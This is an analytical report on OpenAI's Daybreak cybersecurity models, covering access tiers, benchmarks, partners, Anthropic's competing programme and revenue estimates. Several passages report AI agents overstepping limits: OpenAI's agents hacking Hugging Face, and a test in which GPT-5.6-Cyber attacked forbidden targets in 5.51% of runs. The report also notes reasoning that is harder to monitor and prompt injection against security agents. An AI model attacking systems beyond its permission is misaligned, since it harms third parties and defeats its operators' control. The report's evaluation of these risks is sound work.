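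Ready-made patches shrink a backlog of flaws only if they let a team repair flaws faster than new ones are found. Suppose a team repairs 20 flaws a month and a new scanner finds 50, so the backlog grows by 30. If patches let the team repair 40 a month, the backlog still grows by 10. The plugin should therefore help most with flaws a company already knows about, because it then speeds up repairs without adding to the backlog.

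Patch the Planet's backlog has been growing even with expert help. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page gives a slightly earlier count than Trail of Bits does.

| | Earlier count | Early November |
|---|---|---|
| Codebases | 65 | 72 |
| Issues found | 1,885 | 2,055 |
| Patches written | 661 | 679 |
| Patches accepted | 458 | 472 |
| Issues without a patch | 1,224 | 1,376 |

Between the two counts, engineers found 170 issues and wrote 18 patches, or about one patch for every nine new issues. The ratio was probably low partly because seven codebases had just joined and engineers had yet to patch them. But two-thirds of all issues had no patch, so the programme had not removed the bottleneck by November.

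Searching less would not solve the problem either, because attackers can look for the same flaws with freely available models. OpenAI bases its case for speed on this point, which a recent example supports. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* post of 21 October, the security firm Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, and the security company Wiz found the same flaw independently. PHP's maintainers, OpenAI and several security companies then spent two months preparing the fixes and other protections.

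## Daybreak's restricted cybersecurity models and the companies that resell them

Suppose the online shop with the faulty invoice page hires a security tester. To prove that the flaw is real, the tester asks an AI model for a program that logs in as one customer and downloads another customer's invoices. A thief would ask for the same program, and it would work equally well for him. Only the tester has the shop's permission, but the request alone does not show which of them is asking.

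A model with strong security skills is hard to sell like other software, because thieves would buy it too if OpenAI sold it to anyone with a credit card. But a model that refused every risky request would be useless to security testers. OpenAI's general models therefore refuse a good deal of security work, some of it legitimate, and customers who need more can apply for access with fewer refusals. Even a signed contract does not guarantee approval, according to OpenAI's help page on Daybreak access, so demand does not always lead to sales.

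### From Trusted Access for Cyber to GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI's models became much better at hacking in late 2025. Their score on capture-the-flag challenges, where players break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text, rose from 27% in August to 76% in November (OpenAI, *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, 2025). The company announced its first vetting scheme on 5 February 2026 (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). In April it released GPT-5.4-Cyber, its first model made specifically for security work (Riley, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, 2026). The same month it named the first participating organizations and set out the principle that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards" (OpenAI, *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all*, 2026).

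OpenAI launched Daybreak on 11 May, though some reports, such as Digit.fyi's *OpenAI Brings Frontier AI Models to Cyber Defence With Daybreak*, give 12 May. Daybreak combined the vetted models with Codex so that developers could deal with flaws while writing the software. Customers could use the ordinary GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access, or a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber. The preview differed mainly in refusing fewer requests. The full version, released on 22 June, was also better at finding flaws and helping to repair them.

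On 10 August OpenAI divided access into Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red and added GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialized version of its general model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was still investigating how its agents had hacked Hugging Face in July, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) points out. The company said GPT-5.6-Cyber had played no part in the hack.

By then OpenAI had also concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber abilities in its coming model, GPT-6 Astra. Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its system for rating dangerous capabilities. OpenAI released Astra in September with restricted cyber abilities in the public version (Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026)). GPT-6 Cyber, built on Astra and also rated Critical, followed on 5 November. All the earlier Cyber models for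 which OpenAI has given a rating, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, were rated "High" or lower.

A week later OpenAI introduced Daybreak Red Team, which Le Monde Informatique warns is not the same as Daybreak Red. The product uses several agents to test a web application by attacking it. One coordinates, others look for ways in and check that they work, and reviewers examine the results. After a repair, the agents can attack again to see whether it holds. For now OpenAI offers the product only to selected customers, with a waiting list.

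### Who qualifies for Blue and Red

The table gives the access rules as of late November.

| Level | Who can get it | Main uses | Models that refuse less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No special approval | Reviewing and patching code | None |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved adults and organizations | Checking reported flaws, studying malicious software, responding to attacks | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol |
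| Daybreak Red | Approved organizations | Simulated attacks and advanced research on vulnerabilities | All of these, newer general models and GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Red customers with a separate approval | The same, with the strongest cyber model | GPT-6 Cyber |

In August OpenAI described both Blue and Red as open to individuals. It now takes applications for Red only from organizations, though a few individuals have access to it as an exception.

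Blue and Red differ more than their descriptions suggest. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models carried out requests for advanced security work, such as combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Red, completed 95.0%, compared with 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, whose refusals had annoyed researchers.

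Blue does so little on this test because it removes only one of OpenAI's two layers of protection. It lifts the separate filters that screen requests before the model handles them, which helps with everyday defensive work, but the model's training still makes it refuse some requests. The percentages count all responses, whether or not they are correct, so they measure how often the model answers rather than how skilled it is.

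It is less clear whether Red customers may test live systems. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reports that they can't use GPT-5.6-Cyber to look for weak points in production systems. But OpenAI gives such tests as an example of what GPT-5.6 Sol refuses, and says it trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to address those refusals. OpenAI's account is probably more reliable, which would mean that customers may test live systems if the owner has agreed.

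Blue alone does not reduce refusals on OpenAI's newest models, which are GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models, though Blue users whose organization also has Red can get fewer refusals on some of them. This may change, since OpenAI said in November that it was extending early tests of Astra under Blue to more organizations and researchers. For now, a small company with Blue may have to choose between a newer model and an older one that refuses less.

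OpenAI verifies applicants' identities, monitors what they do and requires them to attest that their work is lawful. Since September, individuals have also needed a hardware security key, a physical device that makes a stolen password useless by itself. In an organization, an administrator must turn on access for particular employees or projects. Customers may test only systems they own or have permission to test. They may not pass their access to anyone else or build it into a service for their own clients.

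For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI requires stricter identity and account checks, checks high-risk requests more often, and does extra monitoring for rule-breaking by the model, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*. By default, programs can reach the model only from networks OpenAI has approved.

Vetting customers doesn't stop a model from going beyond its instructions, as happened at Hugging Face. OpenAI therefore built a test that gives the model a hard task alongside easy targets it has no permission to attack. Riley reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked a forbidden target in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. OpenAI saw no violations by GPT-6 Cyber after adding safety instructions.

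That is a big improvement, but the test may overstate it. Eric Wallace, an OpenAI researcher, told reporters that GPT-6 Cyber's training included a simulation of the Hugging Face incident. The test draws on the same incident. A company's real network could present opportunities to misbehave that neither the training nor the test covered.

### How good the models are

The score OpenAI highlighted in June comes from CyberGym, which tests whether an agent can reproduce known vulnerabilities. The agent has to trigger the flaw in the running software, which is harder than describing it but easier than discovering it or using it to take control. OpenAI also reported results on two tests that come closer to those harder tasks.

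| Test | What the agent must do | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce known flaws | 81.8% | 85.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Find flaws in complex software and demonstrate them | 63.1% | 69.8% |
| ExploitGym | Turn known flaws into working attacks | 25.95% | 39.5% |

OpenAI said 85.6% was the highest CyberGym score it had measured for a single model. The May preview had scored 81.9%, almost the same as GPT-5.5, so making the model more willing had not by itself improved its result.

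Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the rival that had most alarmed the security industry that spring, had scored 83%. SoftwareReviews' *GPT-5.5-Cyber* notes that OpenAI left it out of its May chart and showed the weaker Claude Opus 4.7, at 73.1%, instead. Machine Heart's *How GPT-5.5-Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* gives 83.8% for the later Mythos 5. On these figures, GPT-5.5-Cyber led by less than two percentage points in June, and differences in how each company ran the test could easily account for that gap. The scores are also too old to show which company is ahead now, because OpenAI has since released two stronger cyber models.

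CyberGym was a poor way to compare the two companies even in the spring. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both scored close to the maximum on many of the tests first used to compare them, so those tests couldn't show how much better one model was at the hardest work. On newer tests that left more room for higher scores, including ExploitGym, Epoch found that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing attacks.

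The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found a smaller difference. It had both models attempt a 32-step simulated attack on a company. GPT-5.5 completed it in two runs out of ten and Mythos in three, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), and no model had completed it before Mythos. Both models can therefore complete the attack, but ten runs each are too few to show which is better. Two models that each succeed a quarter of the time would get different totals in about four out of five such comparisons.

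OpenAI's August results suggest that Red customers were paying more for a model that would accept their requests than for a more capable one. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym and at finding new flaws and judging their severity. But Sol did better on another test of finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI thinks this was partly because GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes wrote shorter reports. Sol also did better on the standard version of ExploitBench, a harder test of building attacks against Chrome's JavaScript engine. A security team whose requests Sol already accepted would have gained little from Red.

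Outside evidence on the newest models supports this. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security lab Irregular, reports tests the lab ran with OpenAI. Astra, the general model, solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, about two and a half times as many as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 34. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks, even where Astra does not refuse. Irregular found the two broadly comparable, though GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps. Neither got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own set of challenges.

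The flaws that GPT-6 Cyber has found in real software are more impressive than its lead over Astra. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 unknown, high-severity vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. They also built working attacks for 948 vulnerabilities, 588 of them new, in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. An attacker would first need an ordinary account on the machine but could then take complete control of it.

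That is more than five times as many Linux vulnerabilities as in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the increase may come from more computing time or a better search method rather than a better model. Still, specialists had been checking Linux and Firefox for years, and Firefox's maker, Mozilla, itself rated the 81 flaws as serious. Johnson writes that the owners have patched everything, while Riley says only that Mozilla has fixed many of the Firefox flaws.

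### Security companies as sellers and competitors

Most companies will never apply for Daybreak Red, and many have nobody who could use it. OpenAI reaches them through security companies. On 22 June it started a partner programme, now called the Daybreak Defense Network, with firms such as CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks. By September, partners had built the models into more than 35 products and services.

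Daybreak's partners sell products and services that use the restricted models, so they are resellers only in a loose sense. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) explains that access to the models stays with the partners. A partner can build a model into a product, where it performs a limited task, or offer a managed service, in which the partner's own staff use the model and the customer gets the result (OpenAI's *Daybreak Cyber partner program*).

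A hospital, for example, might pay the security company Sophos to watch for weaknesses in its network. Sophos' service uses OpenAI's models to check whether an attacker could exploit a weakness, and reports the evidence. Sophos' analysts then review the proposed repair. The hospital's contract is with Sophos, and the two agree on which systems the work may cover. The hospital does not need to be vetted by OpenAI or know how to use the models.

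OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* describes 16 such uses. For example, CrowdStrike uses the models to rank risks in customers' cloud systems, and Cloudflare combines them with its web traffic data to decide which flaws to fix first. Some of the uses are not finished products. Cisco was still validating its use of Blue and Red when the list appeared, and Akamai, which joined at the start, had said only that it was excited to evaluate the possibilities.

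The arrangement gives OpenAI customers it could not easily win alone, because the partners already know the customers' systems and have their trust. In return, OpenAI gives up some control, since the partner sets the price the hospital pays and could later replace OpenAI's model with a rival's without the hospital noticing much.

Many partners also compete with OpenAI, and more so since November. SpecterOps and NCC Group sell penetration tests, in which specialists break into a client's systems with permission. Daybreak Red Team automates part of that work. HackerOne is using OpenAI's models to help its customers check and repair reported flaws, while OpenAI sells tools that do the same. Companies that mainly watch networks and computers for attacks in progress compete less with OpenAI, because none of its products replaces that work. OpenAI has hired a chief revenue officer, Dali Rajic,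 from the cybersecurity software industry. Shao describes the whole effort as a push to increase sales to businesses.

A dispute over data shows how easily this can cause distrust. In late October OpenAI told people with Blue access on personal accounts that it would use data from their sessions "to improve our models", even if they had opted out of sharing it. Some feared that OpenAI would train models on their methods and then compete with them. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, told Johnson that users could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse. This explanation is plausible, because OpenAI has to monitor high-risk work. But the original message did not include those limits, so a consultant whose income depends on unusual methods had good reason to object.

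### Anthropic's Project Glasswing

Anthropic began with much narrower access. When it unveiled Mythos Preview in April, it gave the model only to vetted partners, through a programme named Project Glasswing. *Section 3*, a summary of the cybersecurity part of Anthropic's safety report on the model, attributes the restriction to Mythos's ability to find unknown flaws and write working attacks with little human help, even in software whose source code is not public.

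OpenAI responded with Daybreak the following month. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI's answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* calls it a more open, though still carefully gated, approach. OpenAI invited applications, including from individuals, and offered different models to people with different needs, whereas Anthropic had chosen a group of partners for one exceptional model. By June OpenAI had also made Trusted Access agreements with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and EU institutions.

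The two approaches have since become more similar. Riley reports that in October Anthropic folded Glasswing into an expanded verification programme with three levels of access. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber first to a small group of Red customers, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos. Google, the third large competitor, offers vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails through its Fairwind programme. OpenAI is therefore no longer unusual in offering vetted access, and customers who find its terms too strict can apply elsewhere.

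### How widely to give access

OpenAI argues that attackers will soon have similar tools whatever it does, and that defenders have limited time to repair their systems first. It therefore wants to equip as many defenders as it can vet. It wrote in June that such abilities should not be "concentrated in the hands of a few", because hospitals, utilities and small software projects need protection as much as large technology companies. In September it added $1 billion in subsidized access, announced in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that companies will be only as secure as the frontier model they defend themselves with and the way they use it. The argument could be right even though OpenAI also makes money from wide access.

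Anthropic argued for narrow access to Mythos because the model could help attackers. If only a few trusted organizations have it, they can find and repair flaws before others can exploit them. Each further approval adds someone who might misuse the model or lose control of an account. If vetting wrongly approved one applicant in a thousand, a programme with 50 members would probably contain no attacker, while one with 10,000 would contain about ten.

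OpenAI accepts part of this, saying in *Request Daybreak Access* that its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and that they work together with other safeguards. One of those safeguards is monitoring, but Campus Technology reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's under some adversarial conditions.

The benefit of restricting a model depends largely on how long the head start lasts. GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos on some tests within about a month, which supports OpenAI's view that holding a model back gains little time. But even a short delay can help defenders. The PHP flaw that GPT-5.6 Sol helped find took two months to repair, and attackers with an equally capable model at the start of that period could have found it too.

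How widely to grant access also depends on whose software is at risk. A small group can protect Linux or Firefox for everyone, because one repair reaches millions of machines. No such group will look at the shop's invoice page, which only the shop and its contractors can fix. Wide access makes the most sense for fixing software like that page, and most of that work needs only Blue or Codex Security. The case for narrow access is strongest for models that build attacks on widely shared software, such as GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI plans to extend that model to all Red customers within weeks of its launch, which gives the maintainers of such software less time than PHP's maintainers needed.

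## What is known about revenue from cybersecurity

OpenAI had not published a figure for its cybersecurity revenue by early December 2026, and none appears to have leaked. The closest available information comes from an interview on 10 November, in which Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, said that coding, cybersecurity products and Dots, OpenAI's AI agent platform for companies, were driving growth in the enterprise business, according to 21世纪经济报道's *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍* (2026). She did not say how much each contributed.

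Friar's other numbers imply that cybersecurity added at most about $2.5 billion in revenue from the second quarter to the third. She said that enterprise revenue had doubled over that period and made up half of the third quarter's $10 billion total. Enterprise revenue therefore rose from about $2.5 billion to $5 billion, but that increase also includes coding, Dots and everything else OpenAI sells to businesses. Public information is consistent with cybersecurity having supplied a tenth of the increase ($250 million in the quarter, or $1 billion annualized) or a hundredth ($100 million annualized).

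### Why the income is hard to isolate

OpenAI's security customers pay in several ways, and most of the money is mixed with other income. For example, a company with ChatGPT subscriptions for 500 programmers may use Codex Security every day or not at all. If the subscription costs the same either way, OpenAI has to choose how much of it to count as cybersecurity revenue.

API use raises the same problem. In August, Daybreak Blue ran on the general model GPT-5.6 Sol at that model's ordinary price, according to OpenAI's price list for developers. A bank might use Sol both to check its code for flaws and to summarize contracts. OpenAI can probably identify some of the cybersecurity use in its own records, because customers' software can request the model under a special Daybreak name, but outsiders see only the total.

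Sales through other companies are even harder to classify. When a hospital pays Sophos to monitor its network, OpenAI earns only what Sophos pays to use the models. According to AWS's *Daybreak Red*, approved customers have also been able to buy GPT-5.6-Cyber through Amazon's cloud service since 12 August, and the charge appears on their Amazon bill. OpenAI has not said whether it counts these sales before or after subtracting any share that Amazon keeps. The same kind of choice explains the difference between its $68 billion and $50 billion headline figures earlier in the year.

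Friar expects sales through cloud companies to become an important source of growth in 2027. She said OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had largely kept it from making such deals, and that she had learned from Anthropic's success how much these deals could bring in. Cybersecurity would probably benefit, since many companies already run their security work in Amazon's cloud.

### Prices and customers

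The specialized model costs three to four times as much as the general one. The last column shows the cost of a hypothetical job in which an agent reads 10 million tokens of code and test results and writes 1 million, without the discount for repeated input.

| Model, at August prices | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Example job |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Blue) | $4.00 | $20.00 | $60 |
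| GPT-5.6-Cyber (Red) | $12.50 | $75.00 | $200 |

AWS Marketplace's *OpenAI Daybreak Red* lists the same prices for GPT-5.6-Cyber, or 10% more for another way of routing requests. Customers there pay for what they use, make no upfront commitment and can cancel at any time. That makes the model easy to try, but OpenAI cannot count on next year's sales the way it could with annual contracts.

In September OpenAI said that thousands of defenders were using Daybreak in 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces, including security companies, defence organizations and law enforcement. It does not appear to have published a later count. One company can have several workspaces, so the number of separate customers may be lower, and some approved users may pay nothing. The table shows how much revenue 2,000 customers would bring in at different levels of spending.

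| Average spending per customer, per year | Annual revenue | Share of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | $50 million | 0.1% |
| $100,000 | $200 million | 0.4% |
| $250,000 | $500 million | 1% |
| $1 million | $2 billion | 4% |

Revenue in the last row would match advertising's pace before Cyber Monday, but would require 5,000 of the $200 jobs per customer per year, or about 20 every working day. A large bank or a security company might need that many, but a small consultancy would not. With thousands of people across 2,000 organizations, each team probably has only a few people, although one person can run many agents. Based on the September count, Daybreak access was probably earning much less than advertising. Codex Security subscriptions and customers who joined in the autumn would add to cybersecurity revenue.

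Few customers have described what they buy. *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* (Mboizi, 2026) quotes Dhawal Sharma, an executive at the security company Zscaler, who says OpenAI helps Zscaler keep track of its AI systems and continuously test them by attacking them. Sharma does not mention what Zscaler pays. Consultancies such as Accenture, PwC and KPMG have joined the partner programme and could become large buyers because of their size, but they may still be working out what to sell.

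Netskope, an established security company that protects companies' cloud and network traffic, had annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its current subscriptions) of $960 million at the end of October, up 27% from a year earlier, according to Telecompaper's *Netskope names new CFO as Q3 revenues grow 27%*. If OpenAI's cybersecurity business had the same recurring revenue, it would make up less than 2% of OpenAI's annualized revenue and equal about 8% of the $12.5 billion gap between that revenue and OpenAI's internal outlook.

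### New models as a source of income

OpenAI has not announced prices or release dates for the planned cybersecurity models that 박 mentions. They would follow GPT-6 Cyber, which Riley counts as OpenAI's fourth cyber model of 2026. When it launched GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also made GPT-5.6-Cyber available to every Red customer and created a separate Red group for defenders of critical infrastructure.

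A new cyber model adds revenue only if customers use it more, or pay more for it, than they would a general model. When a team moves one of the example jobs from Sol to GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI takes in an extra $140. Customers pay the higher price largely to avoid refusals, so OpenAI could lose much of the premium if it let more of them use GPT-6 Astra with fewer refusals. Competition from Google and Anthropic also limits how much OpenAI can charge.

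OpenAI may also change what it charges for. Friar said in September that it was experimenting with prices based on business outcomes instead of use, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Offers AI For Chip Design, Touts Cost Advantage Over Open-Source*. She did not tie this to security, but a security customer could pay for each patch it accepts. Customers would stop paying for false alarms, and OpenAI could report this income separately, but it would bear the cost of every search that found nothing. In Patch the Planet, fewer than a quarter of findings led to an accepted patch. Under such pricing, OpenAI would have had to recover the cost of all the work from those findings.

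### The $1 billion for frontline defenders

OpenAI's largest public figure for cybersecurity is a commitment to provide $1 billion in subsidized access, training, technical support and partnerships, rather than a revenue figure. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, announced the program, Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, to 300 security leaders at its headquarters on 3 September. OpenAI aims to have defenders use the $1 billion within six months, by early March 2027.

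The offer is for organizations that protect essential services on small budgets, including water and power utilities, state and local governments, community and regional banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. OpenAI started the programme in the United States and said it would extend it to partner countries within weeks.

After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI had earlier offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free API credits, Daybreak access and technical help. According to OpenAI, teams used the support to review code and system settings, write patches and confirm the fixes while the water kept running. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* notes that the new $1 billion commitment is a thousand times larger.

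OpenAI has not reported how much of the $1 billion defenders have used. At an even pace, they would have used half of it by 3 December. At the start of November, OpenAI was still inviting organizations to register their interest on its Daybreak page. The same page lists $17 million in credits and direct support for open-source security, but that is also an amount committed, not an amount used, and it may be separate from the $1 billion. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* states that applying guarantees neither funding nor access to a model.

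OpenAI is also running a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which helps thousands of American public bodies defend against cyberattacks. The pilot combines Daybreak access with training, but OpenAI has not disclosed how many organizations are in the first group. OpenAI said a meeting for utilities in early September drew participants from 40 states and the District of Columbia, who together serve more than half the US population. Help Net Security notes that this figure describes attendance at the meeting, so it does not show how many participants signed up.

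Spending the $1 billion within six months would be difficult. If the programme reached 2,000 organizations, as many as had any Daybreak access in September, each would have to use an average of $500,000 worth of access and support. A small-town water utility may not own enough code to need that much. It also needs people who can judge the findings and repair systems that control pumps and valves, and Axios notes that many such organizations lack these workers. Part of the money therefore goes to training, but six months is a short time to build a team. Large power companies and state governments could each use far more, so the total depends largely on how many of them take part.

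### What the credits are worth

Credits that OpenAI gives away bring in no cash, though $1 billion of use in six months is an annual pace of $2 billion, about what advertising was earning before Cyber Monday. Help Net Security describes the $1 billion as credit against OpenAI's own products, so most of its cost to OpenAI should be for computing and the staff who provide training and support.

That cost is probably well below $1 billion. Sacra projects that OpenAI will spend $14.1 billion on inference in 2026, about 40% of the $35 billion in revenue projected for the year. If computing also costs 40% of the credits' list price, OpenAI would spend about $400 million if all the credits were used, less than 1% of the $45 billion it expects to burn in 2026. The actual percentage could be lower than 40%, because the inference projection also covers free ChatGPT users, who bring in little revenue.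 Training and support would cost OpenAI more than computing per dollar of stated value, because it has to pay people to provide them.

Recipients of subsidized access may also still pay part of the price. If OpenAI covered 80%, a utility that used $100,000 of Daybreak would pay $20,000, and OpenAI would collect $250 million in cash while giving $1 billion in subsidies. OpenAI has not announced what share recipients pay.

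It is unknown whether OpenAI counts the credits in its annualized revenue. Under ordinary accounting rules, a company does not book revenue for something it gives away. But annualized revenue is an informal measure, and Forlini notes that figures leaked from private AI companies often do not follow accepted accounting practice. Landymore describes a projection of future use, which would include the credits if it valued all use at list price and OpenAI did not subtract them.

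If OpenAI counted the credits as revenue, and defenders' use of them grew by $500 million in annualized terms over the two flat months, from the end of September to the end of November, then a flat total of $50 billion would mean that annualized revenue from what customers paid fell by $500 million. Nobody has reported that OpenAI counts credits this way, and the effect would be small if few defenders have used them.

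### Public service or future customers

The choice of recipients supports OpenAI's description of the programme as a public service. Volunteers who maintain open-source software will probably never buy much, and small utilities have little to spend. But an attack on a small utility can harm a whole town, and a repair to widely used open-source code protects people who have no connection with OpenAI. The short deadline also fits OpenAI's argument that defenders have little time.

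The terms of the help are consistent with a plan to win customers. Recipients can spend the credits only on OpenAI's products, and by March their staff will know those products better than a rival's. OpenAI did not say in its announcement what happens to a utility that relies on Daybreak when its credits run out. OpenAI's revenue chief, Dali Rajic, was previously president of Wiz, and the company praised Rajic's experience of selling to large enterprises and technical customers.

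As a way to find customers, however, the programme looks expensive. If recipients used the full billion and then kept paying for use at a tenth of that rate, they would bring in $200 million a year, or $120 million after computing costs of 40%. OpenAI would then need more than three years to recover the programme's $400 million computing cost. To recover it in one year, about a third of the use would have to continue at full price, which is a lot to expect from organizations OpenAI chose because they lack money. Direct sales alone do not explain the programme well. OpenAI may expect a larger benefit from its reputation with governments and big companies, which is compatible with also wanting to protect water systems.

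### Buyers' doubts

A company that makes OpenAI part of its defences also becomes dependent on it. Mboizi argues that businesses can limit this dependence by using Daybreak through security tools they already have. This makes it easier to keep those tools, but they may still stop working well if OpenAI raises its price or withdraws access. Customers who request a model by its general Daybreak name also risk an unexpected price change, because OpenAI can put a newer model behind the name and charge a different price for it. They can avoid this by requesting an exact model. Customers can also move to Anthropic or Google, though those who need the restricted models would have to be vetted again.

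Doubts about OpenAI's own security are harder to settle. A buyer has to give OpenAI's tools access to private code and records of unrepaired flaws. Daybreak is designed to keep a shared file that maps the customer's systems, lists the people responsible for them and stores evidence from earlier investigations. This saves repeated work, but a thief who obtained the file would know where to begin an attack.

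After the Hugging Face break-in, buyers also have to consider what an agent might do with legitimate access. The Amazon listing shows several security certifications for OpenAI, including SOC 2 and ISO 27001. These cover how a company protects its systems and data, and provide little evidence of whether an agent will stay within its instructions. GPT-6 Cyber's low rate of attacks on forbidden targets is more relevant, though it comes from OpenAI's own test.

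An outsider could also try to misdirect an agent through prompt injection, by hiding instructions in material the model reads. Security agents are exposed to this because they study suspicious files and code from strangers. Mboizi notes that in OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6, such attacks succeeded more often when the model worked as an agent. He advises buyers to check which data the tools can reach, where a person must approve an action, and how someone independent will verify each repair before it goes live. Those checks take staff time, which raises the total cost of using Daybreak and may slow sales to the companies that most need help.
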